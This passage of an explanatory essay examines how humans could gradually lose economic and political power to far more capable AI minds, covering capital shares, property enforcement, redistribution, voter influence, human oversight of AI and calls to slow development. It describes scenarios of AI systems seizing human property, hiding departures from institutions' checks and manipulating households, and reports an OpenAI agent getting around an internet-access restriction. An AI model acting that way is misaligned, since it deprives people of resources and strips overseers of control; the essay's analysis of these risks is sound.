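The residents whose weaker agents bargained with the data centres still gained £450,000, but their share of the region's wealth fell because the data centres gained more. According to the fifth premise, once posthuman minds ran the economy, people would still formally own property but it would no longer give them power. This could happen without anyone abolishing human property, if other owners' wealth grew faster or if people kept all their land but no longer decided what happened on it.

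### Why income would move from workers to owners

Most people today influence how resources are used mainly through work. Wages give them money to spend, and they can threaten to stop working, as an engineer who repairs substations might. Owners need workers because capital, the economists' word for everything productive besides labour, is of little use without them. A third hammer hardly helps someone with two hands, so as capital accumulates, each extra piece earns less and each worker becomes more valuable.

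How far this protects wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with equipment when wages rise relative to the cost of equipment. If σ is constant, K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, then

capital income / labour income = A × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where A is a constant. Suppose capital receives a third of all income, and capital per worker then grows 100-fold. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 0.5%. If σ is 2, it rises to 83% and keeps rising as capital accumulates.

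The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that capital has long been easy to substitute for labour, so inequality grows until a war or another shock interrupts it. Many economists disagreed. Rognlie (2016) found that, outside housing, the recent rise in capital's share of income in large rich countries had only reversed an earlier fall.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, accept that Piketty was wrong about the past but think AI will probably make him right about the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Robots that could do whatever people do would change this, because they could do the work that capital now needs people for. Trammell and Patel define "full automation" as a state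 in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work, even for high wages, but wages would be a vanishing share of total income. Ownership would then be almost the only economic source of influence.

### Who would own the machines

Wealth is already much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. About half of what the poorer half own is real estate, mostly their homes, and ordinary houses don't help produce robots or electricity.

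If everyone saved the same fraction of their income after full automation, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich tend to save more and earn better returns, partly because many of the fastest-growing firms are private and closed to small investors. In the past, their saving also raised wages, which limited how far incomes diverged, but it would no longer do so after full automation.

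Brilliant investors would lose their advantage, since anyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would end up with the people who started out richest, saved most and took the right amount of risk. One guide to that amount is the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. A gambler with a 60% chance of winning each of a series of even-money bets should stake 60% − 40% = 20% of his wealth each time. If he staked everything each time, he would almost certainly lose it all, and if he staked 1%, he would fall behind gamblers who followed the rule.

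Their main remedy is a steep, progressive global tax on capital. A single country could not easily impose one, because owners could invest their new profits elsewhere. An investor who started with equal amounts of capital in a high-tax and a low-tax country, and put all new profits into the low-tax one, would have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax country after about a decade if returns were 5% a year. If returns were 100%, this would take at most a year.

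### Could labour keep a large share after all?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that capital's share could rise, but thinks it might stop at 70% or 80%. Labour's share would approach zero only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task or capital grew without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if each additional machine earns more than investors demand, however many machines already exist. Investors want perhaps 3% a year for waiting, plus compensation for the value their machines lose. Since rapid progress makes last year's machines obsolete, that loss could be 30% a year, and machines would then have to earn more than 33% a year forever.

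Self-replicating factories might manage this. If £100 worth of robots could build another £100 worth in a year without human help, they would earn 100% a year. If they needed four years, they would earn about 25% a year, and investors would stop adding to them. A shortage of land or minerals might also halt the growth of capital, but the income would then go to their owners, leaving people who live by their work no better off.

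Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax, and the tax takes half their returns. They will fund fewer machines until those machines earn 10% before tax, and wages will fall because each worker has less equipment. Trammell and Patel had already accepted that their tax would slow growth, and thought it was worth it to limit inequality. Albrecht's objection matters more the more people depend on wages. A 10% pay cut would be serious for someone with only a salary, but someone who received £50,000 a year from the tax and £500 in wages would lose just £50.

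Labour might keep its share for a different reason, which is that people want some things from other people. Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects workers to move into a "relational sector", where the human provider is part of what the customer is paying for. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, uses a formula to show that even a mild preference of this kind could be enough. If K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services, each person's satisfaction is

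10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can contribute up to ten times as much as human services. But each additional one is worth less than the last, so their price falls as people acquire more. If L stays at 1, human labour's share of spending is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, because machines would also invent new things for people to want. Nobody else can make original Coca-Cola, yet its share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth now because other firms kept introducing new drinks. People's time is also limited, so they might decline even a free concert by a human singer to spend the evening on something machines offer. He grants that some human performances may never have a substitute. In a response below Imas's essay, he also objected to predicting future tastes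 from what billionaires buy today, because nobody could have used the budgets of rich people in medieval England to predict how an American on $40,000 spends money now.

Trammell notes that even if labour keeps a large share, a few famous performers might receive most of it. The region's residents would then earn about as little from work as under full automation.

### How fast a share can shrink

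Trammell and Patel assume that people would own the capital. In a comment below their essay, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit expected the human share to fall to roughly zero. He argued that rapid technological change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would know better than people which kinds would be profitable.

Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how long this might take. Let H be the wealth that people steer and P the wealth that posthuman minds steer. If H grows at rate h and P at rate p, then after t years

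H/P = (H₀/P₀) × e^(−(p − h)t),

where H₀ and P₀ are the starting amounts. If people start with 99% of all wealth, the two sides are equal after ln 99/(p − h) years, or about 4.6/(p − h). That is 92 years if posthuman wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster, and 23 years if it grows 20 points faster. After the same period again, people would have 1%.

People need not become poorer as their share of resources shrinks. If their wealth grows at 5% a year and posthuman wealth at 10%, people will be 99 times richer than they were at the start by the time posthuman wealth equals theirs. They might see little reason to complain until they had much less to bargain with.

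The human growth rate, h, is roughly the return on people's wealth minus what they spend, with both as a percentage of that wealth, plus whatever they save from wages. Suppose posthuman minds earn 10% a year and reinvest it all, and people have no wages:

| What human owners do | h | Years until the two sides are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 10% and spend nothing | 10% | Never |
| Earn 10% and spend 4% | 6% | 115 |
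| Earn 7% and spend 4% | 3% | 66 |
| Hire better advisers, earn 9% and spend 4% | 5% | 92 |

Better advisers would delay parity by 26 years in this example, but they could not prevent it while people spent a larger fraction of their wealth than their rivals did. Even if people could match whatever their rivals do, as the strategy-stealing argument claims, they would keep their share only if they also saved as much.

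With faster growth, small mistakes would erode the human share of wealth sooner. If people always earned nine-tenths of the rate of return that posthuman minds earned, and neither side spent anything, posthuman minds would match human wealth in 460 years at a posthuman return of 10%, or in 46 years at a return of 100%.

An average for all people can also hide what happens to most of them. Suppose 1% of human wealth belongs to people who save everything and earn the full posthuman return, while everyone else falls behind. The savers start with 0.99% of all wealth and posthuman minds with 1%. Since the two grow at the same rate, humanity's share never falls below about half. But in the long run the savers and their heirs own almost all of that share, so a steady human share would not mean that most people had kept their influence.

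The growth gap would not stay constant for decades. A human majority could tax the faster-growing side, for example, or posthuman minds could run into a shortage of land. The formula also assumes that both sides respect each other's property.

### Who would enforce a human's claim?

Suppose a resident owns a field that the grid planners want for solar panels, and she refuses to sell. Today, if they installed the panels anyway, she could go to court, and the police would remove the panels if necessary. If posthuman minds had more power than the police, she would keep the field only if someone else enforced her claim or the planners found it worthwhile to leave her alone.

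Hanson, in *Prefer Law To Values*, compares humans in a world of far more capable minds to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need neighbours who respect their property, whatever else those neighbours value. In a passage that Foresight Institute's *Overcoming Bias* reposted, he adds that people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he argues that enforcing contracts between generations is easier than proving that machines and all their successors will have benign values.

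In Hanson's view, posthuman minds would protect human property out of self-interest. A posthuman mind that owned a power station would want courts to stop others from seizing it, and human owners could bring their claims to the same courts. This depends on there being several posthuman owners, none of them strong enough to protect its property without law, and on the courts treating human and posthuman owners alike.

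Guive Assadi proposes in *The case for AI property rights* to strengthen that incentive by letting AI systems own property. They would then have something to lose if the legal system collapsed, and each would fear that if humans lost their property, it might be next. Suppose 100 AI owners, each with £500 million, could seize all human land and gain £1 million each, but doing so would raise by one percentage point the chance that any one of them later lost everything to the others. Each owner's expected loss would be £5 million, so each would do better to leave the land alone.

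The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* makes a similar case using game theory. It argues that under present law, people and AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does best to disable it, although both would be better off at peace. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, the two sides could make many small trades, and each would lose future trade by attacking.

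Other writers think the discussion takes property too much for granted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, quotes Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law to showing the sea a card with the words "I OWN YOU" on it. Kulveit likewise regards faith in shares of AI companies as a second stage of denial, after faith in the lasting value of human labour. If posthuman minds did not care about human law and nobody could compel them to follow it, nobody would protect human owners' property. But posthuman minds, unlike the sea, might have many property disputes with one another, so Yudkowsky's comparison is more convincing for a single dominant mind, or a group that never quarrels, than for many rivals.

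Mowshowitz argues that even in that case, rival AI systems could agree to respect one another's property and take everything that belonged to people. He says groups with power have often done this to groups that had wealth but no power. The history of the Osage supports him, since white residents' property was secure under the same courts that let guardians rob the Osage. If the boundary between the groups were clear to everyone, robbing one group would not make the other feel less safe. In the earlier example, the £5 million expected loss would disappear and the £1 million gain would remain.

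He also argues that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with all the capital even without theft. Assadi's proposal might therefore protect the resident's field from seizure but give posthuman minds an initial 1% of wealth, which could then outgrow hers.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers when theft would be worthwhile. At first glance, a stronger party takes someone's property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the owner would produce with it. Suppose the region's land is worth £150 million to the planners and would cost £20 million to seize, while leaving it with the residents brings the planners £10 million a year in trade. If the planners discount the future at 5% a year, that trade is worth £200 million to them, more than the £130 million they would net from theft. At 10%, the trade is worth only £100 million, so they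 prefer theft. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in an automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, which would make patience rarer. Full automation would also leave the residents with less to trade. The cost of theft itself, including the damage to the planners' own legal order, would then have to deter them.

Ben Thompson, who writes about technology companies, doubts that property rules would stay the same. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he finds it odd to expect AI with such abilities to remain under human control and obey property law as people understood it in 2025. He thinks AI that nobody can control is more realistic, but he also says that people's ideas about property would probably change if machines made everything abundant. In that case, a human government might take the field and give the resident something else, and most of her neighbours might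 approve.

People might also enforce their claims by threatening to do damage. Trammell and Patel suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and they mention that the ability to engineer viruses might become widespread. Kulveit replied that viruses mostly endanger people, not machines, and that a state would have good reason to restrict a population that could make them. The resident would be safer if she could cut off something the planners needed, such as electricity, but they would probably want to secure their supply before quarrelling with her.

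### Can redistribution deliver the outcome people want?

If human owners were losing their share, a government could tax posthuman wealth and give the proceeds to people. The classic argument that such transfers can be enough is the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics. An allocation is Pareto-efficient if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. According to the theorem, under certain conditions a government can achieve any Pareto-efficient allocation by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. If the residents want homes to have more of the 1,000 megawatts, the council can give households money or rights to power without planning the grid itself.

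Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks whether this would still work in what he calls a superintelligent economy. He defines such an economy by comparing AI systems with the institutions that govern them. Take a class of tasks, D, that matters for verifying, responding to or enforcing something. If an AI system's capability at D is κ_AI(D) and the institutions' capability is κ_inst(D), the economy is superintelligent when, for some D,

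κ_AI(D) > λ × κ_inst(D),

where λ is a threshold above 1 that somebody sets in advance. For example, if λ is 10 and a regulator can examine 100 contracts before the deadline for objections, a planner that can write 30,000 sound ones in that time far exceeds the threshold. The definition is broad, because a large advantage at one relevant task is enough.

Perrier then lists seven conditions that must all hold if institutions are to bring about a chosen outcome in the theorem's usual way and confirm that they have done so. Each could fail in the region:

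| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Suitable prices exist | All-or-nothing choices leave no prices that lead to the chosen outcome |
| Institutions have settled whose welfare counts | Courts disagree about whether the planners' welfare counts |
| The law protects rights that money cannot replace | Households receive cash but lose the right to stay in their homes |
| A stable rule settles which of an AI system's preferences count | A planner wants different things in different settings |
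| Nobody manipulates preferences between transfer and trade | An AI system talks households into selling their power rights cheaply |
| Rules govern copying and self-modification where these matter | A planner makes 1,000 copies of itself, and each claims a share |
| Institutions can detect any harmful departure from the chosen outcome | Records show power going to homes when it went to data centres |

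His definition most directly threatens the last condition, because planners could break it if they were far better at hiding a departure than the council was at finding one. The rule against manipulation is also vulnerable, because a household that changed its mind even briefly could sell a valuable right in that time.

A superintelligent economy would not necessarily violate these conditions. An AI system's advantage might lie in tasks unrelated to the grid, or the council might require the planners to use tamper-proof meters. Perrier's theorem also doesn't rule out reaching the same outcome by some other method, and he doesn't estimate how likely any failure is. Ordinary economies rarely meet even the classical conditions in full, yet taxes and benefits still help people. The residents could gain a lot from redistribution even if they couldn't rely on it to produce exactly the outcome they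 had chosen.

### Owning a resource and choosing its use

Suppose a resident has £1 million in a fund that owns solar farms and data centres. An AI system chooses every site, contract and customer. If the fund grows at 10% a year, compounded continuously, she has about £148 million after 50 years. Her only decision may have been to leave the money there, and the region would look the same if she had wanted more homes and fewer data centres.

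She could still use her formal authority to tell the fund to build homes first, even if she doesn't understand its contracts. If it obeys, her wishes affect the outcome. But if that instruction lowers her return from 10% to 8%, after 50 years she has about £55 million, while a neighbour who left the same investment alone has £148 million. Over time, owners who interfere with the most profitable plan lose share of the economy to owners who don't.

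Spending gives her more direct influence. If she spends £500,000 on a house by the sea, somebody uses land, energy and materials to build it because she wanted it. She can judge the house without knowing how the builders organised their supplies. Trammell and Patel describe a similar split in a fully automated economy where the state owned all capital. People would receive cash, decide what to consume and take part in politics, but would make no decisions about production.

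Under the dilution formula, using this influence also reduces her future share, because whatever she spends stops growing. The surest way to keep her share is to reinvest nearly everything and accept whatever use brings the best return. Trammell and Patel advise people who want a lasting share to restrict what they and their heirs can do with it, and they expect trusts that limit spending to become more important. Her grandchildren might then be beneficiaries of an enormous fortune that they could neither spend freely nor direct.

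## Would governments still answer to voters?

The resident whose fund grew without her direction would still have a vote. If she wanted homes to get more of the region's 1,000 megawatts, she could help elect a council that agreed with her. She would not understand the grid plan, but voters have never understood most of what their governments do, and they still influence it. Whether voters could influence governments in a world with posthuman minds depends on how they do it now.

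### How people vote on what they do not understand

Voters can judge a government by its results. Someone who knows nothing about interest rates still notices when food gets more expensive, and may vote against the government because of it. The method is crude. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimated that 2.8 million Americans voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. But a government that expects voters to punish bad results has a reason to avoid the ones it can control.

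Voters also take hints from groups whose interests they know. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing insurance ballot measures. Arthur Lupia, another political scientist, questioned people as they left polling stations in Los Angeles County. Voters who knew little about the measures, but knew what the insurance industry wanted, voted much like well-informed people. If a government disappoints them, voters can also dismiss it without working out what it should have done instead.

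The cognitive gap would damage some of these methods more than others. Residents could still punish a council for cold homes and high bills. The results of a fifty-year plan would mostly come too late for voters to punish the council responsible, but voters already have this problem with reservoirs and pensions.

Voters' ability to rely on hints would suffer more. This shortcut worked in California because voters knew the insurers had opponents who wanted something else. Suppose instead that every party in the region gets its advice from the same planners. If a million voters each have a 51% chance of choosing the better policy, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will almost certainly choose it. If they all follow one adviser that is wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong just as often. AI systems might also change voters' minds directly, as they did in the experiments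 with champion debaters.

Residents could still vote out the council. But the new councillors would need somebody to run the grid, and if only the old planners could do it, the councillors would probably sign the same plan. Residents therefore need rival advisers and planners more than they need to understand them.

### Governments that no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that elections are only part of what makes governments serve people. Governments also depend on their people for taxes, work and soldiers. The paper's argument does not require hostile AI or a sudden leap in AI ability.

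1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI systems do that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
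5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that being needed protects people. Taxes show how this might work. Suppose a council gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on residents' incomes and 10% from taxes on data centres' profits. Moving electricity from homes and local firms to the data centres would lower residents' incomes by 2% and raise the data centres' profits by 5%. The council would lose 1.2% of its revenue and gain 0.5%, so it has a financial reason to refuse. If residents later supply 5% of its revenue and data centres 80%, the council would lose 0.1% and gain 4%, so it would have a financial reason to agree.

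Police and soldiers also constrain a government, because they may refuse orders or let someone else overthrow it if it treats the population they come from too badly. Automated forces would have no such ties to the population. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a state predict unrest and stop it early, which would take away the threat of revolt that people have always had as a last resort.

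Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state can't be relied on to correct a bad economy, or a healthy culture to correct a bad state, because power in one system can be used to harm another as easily as to correct it. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes. Even a successful correction can move the problem elsewhere. If the council taxes the data centres and pays every household an income, nobody goes short, but households now depend for money on a council that no longer depends on them.

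Culture would also lose a safeguard. In the past, an idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to die out with them. An idea that AI systems create and pass on could survive no matter how much it harmed people.

The result might look like success for a long time. Crime would fall, public services would improve and people would keep voting, while politicians relied on AI for advice on what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was.

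### Oil states and pensioners

No country has yet replaced its people's work with AI, so the evidence for this argument has to come from comparisons. Kulveit and colleagues use the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. If governments respond to their people because they need them, oil money should make them less responsive. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to.

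That paper also wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oil money doesn't determine how a government treats its people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog have compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

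Scholars also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier studies compared different countries over short periods, so lasting differences between those countries might explain the results. They followed countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to weaken democracy. Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured oil profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, averaging over two centuries obscures the effect.

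Norway is the best example of a democracy that kept answering to voters after it became rich from oil. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* (2025) describes an index in which Norway's democratic accountability remains very high, although inequality is rising and trust in institutions is falling. Norway already had stable elections and a capable civil service when it found oil. This suggests sound institutions can outlast the need that may have produced them, at least for half a century, and that a country should build them before it becomes rich.

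But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and pump the oil. We can learn from oil states how governments behave when they don't need their people's taxes, but little about how they would behave if they needed nothing from their people. That gap is more worrying given why Oman was generous. Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt, and automated police could remove that threat.

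Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. This is good evidence that votes influence governments even when the state doesn't need the voters' labor or military service. Someone who doubts this could answer that workers support pensions because they expect to draw one, and that pensioners have working children who would be angry if the state abandoned them. In a fully automated economy, there would be no workers to support pensions for either reason.

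### Who would lose power, and would they resist?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that governments may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. He expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials, and sees little reason why they would lose it too. Only a few states and companies lead in AI. If their AI systems were aligned, the people in charge could ask for truthful warnings and would have strong reasons to agree on limits. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

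Kulveit doubts that people who hold formal power would keep real control. He compares them to the British monarch. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides what the taxes are or how to spend them. An AI system that served the institution faithfully might reduce a president to the same role. One objection to the comparison is that people noticed when English kings lost their power, since Parliament fought a civil war against one of them and executed him. Davidson also thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

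Even if Davidson is right about who keeps power, most of the region's residents would lose theirs. His other objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with better knowledge and with AI's help. But people can respond only if they still have the means to do so when they notice the problem. A general strike works only while the economy needs workers, so residents who wait for overwhelming evidence may still be able to protest but have nothing left to withhold.

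People might act much sooner. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and depict a society that slides towards disaster almost without opposition. He points out that people respond to what they believe is coming, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The expectation of mass unemployment could likewise lead to strikes, new parties and bans before any AI system could do the jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments deal with AI and work, lists slowing the adoption of labour-replacing technology among the policies parties might choose.

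Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but conflict could also speed up the decline. In his account of the twentieth century, war drew science, business and government closer together and produced more powerful weapons. A country that expected a struggle over AI might automate its army first.

### A model in which capacity only falls

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes that governments could lose the ability to resist through policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower and larger dangers. Systems built to hold attention make crises more prominent, so governments move money and staff from prevention to emergencies and hand more decisions to AI because it is faster. Officials then get less practice at judging for themselves, which makes handing over the next decision look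 more sensible. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep applying the values people gave them at the start, and nobody still has the skill to revise those values.

The model represents this with one main equation. If C is people's capacity to question and change AI recommendations, its value the following year is

C × (1 − δD − α),

where D is the share of decisions that governments delegate, δ is the yearly loss from delegation, and α is the yearly loss from disuse, which applies only when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 8% and α at 9%. If governments delegate everything, capacity shrinks by 17% a year and about 6% of it remains after 15 years. He puts the point of no return 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 with ordinary safeguards such as formal rights to challenge a decision.

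This equation has no term for hiring, training or reform, so capacity (C) can only stay level or fall, whatever positive values the two rates have. Sahoo repeats the calculation with slower and faster losses and reaches the threshold after 8 to 50 years. He takes this as a sign that the outcome is robust, but the calculations could hardly have come out otherwise, because he assumed the decline and never tested it.

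The historical evidence is weak as well. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, which he describes as a fall from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was closer to 5%. His sources for how fast unused skills fade include a paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. He acknowledges that one country's budget cannot establish the pattern and that his rates are uncertain.

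The paper is therefore a hypothesis expressed in numbers. Its most useful part is a list of things to measure, including how often people challenge AI recommendations and how much more slowly people make decisions than the systems they oversee. The region's council could start recording both now. If challenges became rare while audits kept finding mistakes, the council would have a warning that does not depend on any equation.

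### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Lawmakers have begun to require human involvement in some decisions. In 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. A law like this gives a dismissed worker a person to question and a court someone to hold responsible. It changes who loses their job only if the person responsible sometimes rejects the AI system's recommendation.

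Research on human reviewers is mostly discouraging. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested people in a simulated flight task. People with a usually reliable automated aid missed 41% of the events the aid failed to point out, while people without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid made a recommendation that the other instruments showed was wrong, people followed it about 65% of the time.

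Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

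Reviewers did better in a real workplace, a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. Staff there used a program that scored the risk to each child, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff followed the program's recommendation less often when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which gave them independent grounds to doubt a score.

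This makes independent information and time more important than a signature. A manager who signs 200 dismissals in an afternoon has just over a minute for each. Reviewers also get less practice at spotting mistakes as systems improve. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer examines 20 a day, she sees a mistake about once every ten working weeks. A councillor who reviewed the grid planners would also depend on them for most of what she knew about the grid.

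Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He warned that requiring oversight can make a bad system look acceptable and shift the blame to the reviewer. He would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it starts using the system. For the region, that might mean mixing 50 deliberately faulty plans with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject.

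Audits give the job of checking to outsiders, as an Illinois law does. An auditor can spend weeks on one system and does not have to keep up with its daily decisions. But an audit's usefulness to the public is limited by the evidence the auditor can publish, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed.

Kulveit and colleagues support rules that reserve critical decisions for people, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more such a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by getting around it, and countries without the rule may gain an advantage. They see more promise in AI delegates that represent people faithfully, faster democratic procedures, and a requirement that AI systems produce laws and plans people can understand.

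### Speed and the calls to slow down

A rule that arrives too late may have to deal with a problem many times larger than the one that prompted it. If a problem doubles in size every d months and a government takes L months to respond, it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

before the response takes effect. Suppose the council needs two years to pass a rule on contracts that the planners write, and the number of those contracts doubles every four months. There will be 64 times as many by the time the rule applies. If the number doubled only once a year, there would be four times as many. The council would get the same improvement by passing the rule in eight months, because only the ratio of the two times matters.

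Delay also increases dependence on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that accept it, until essential services cannot run without AI and people have lost the skills to take over. This would make it even harder for the region's council to take back the grid.

These are reasons to slow AI development even if one expects it to turn out well. In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for a slowdown in a letter, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. In the formula, slower progress makes d longer, and evaluators could make L shorter by telling governments about a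 problem sooner.

A pause alone would do little. If development stopped for two years and then resumed at the old rate, the council would be as far behind as before if it had passed nothing in the meantime. The pause would be valuable if governments used it to write rules, train inspectors or test their reviewers.

The main objection to a moratorium is that rivals would not stop. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces want some of the abilities that a moratorium would treat as warning signs, and that without verification each side would assume the other was continuing in secret. Suppose a country gains £10 billion from a secret project if it goes undetected, but loses £30 billion to sanctions if inspectors find it. The country gains on average by cheating unless the chance of discovery is at least 25%. With no inspectors, the size of the penalty makes no difference. Hendrycks and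 colleagues would rely instead on the threat of sabotage, expecting states to disable any rival project that seemed about to give its owner dominance. Sabotage might slow the most aggressive projects, but voters would have no part in it.

Slowing down also harms some of the people it is meant to protect, since a medicine that arrives two years later is no use to someone who dies in the meantime. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

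By early October 2026, the calls had produced promises and some pauses. Anthropic had committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so voters who think a company has broken it can only hope that the government or a competitor will object.

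## Would augmenting people close the gap?

The residents could try to catch up with the far cleverer planners by augmenting themselves. A resident who caught up fully could read the grid plan for herself, but by Bostrom's definition she would be a posthuman mind. Augmentation closes the gap one person at a time and doesn't directly help those who stay behind. It also has to happen before the residents lose the influence they want to protect.

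### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each, and the parents can implant the one with the best genetic prospects for some trait. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much this could raise a child's IQ, assuming that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above it, so the expected gain is about 11.5 points when choosing from ten and 19 from a hundred.

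Those estimates assumed much better genetic tests than anyone had. Laboratories rank embryos with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of DNA variants. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that explained about 4% of the variation in IQ. They simulated the embryos of 500 couples and found an average gain of about 3 points from choosing the best of ten. With five embryos, the typical number from one round of IVF, the gain was about 2.5. They also derived an approximate formula for the gain:

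0.77 × 15 × r × √(ln n) points,

where n is the number of embryos and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. Extra embryos soon stop helping, since 1,000 of them give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. Better scores help more. A score that explained four times as much of the variation would double the gain from ten embryos to about 6 points.

Sources disagree on how good the scores can get. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the upper limit at 9 points for the best of ten embryos, based on data from 2016 and 2017. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at about 6, using a later study that compared siblings. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that scores look more accurate among strangers than among siblings because they partly pick up ancestry and the homes that parents provide, both of which embryos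 from one couple share. But the limit of 6 may rise, because today's scores miss rare variants and IQ tests are imprecise.

Selecting embryos for IQ could raise the average, but the result for any one family would be uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents who choose from ten embryos using a genetic score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ would be about 106, with about a one in four chance of scoring below 100.

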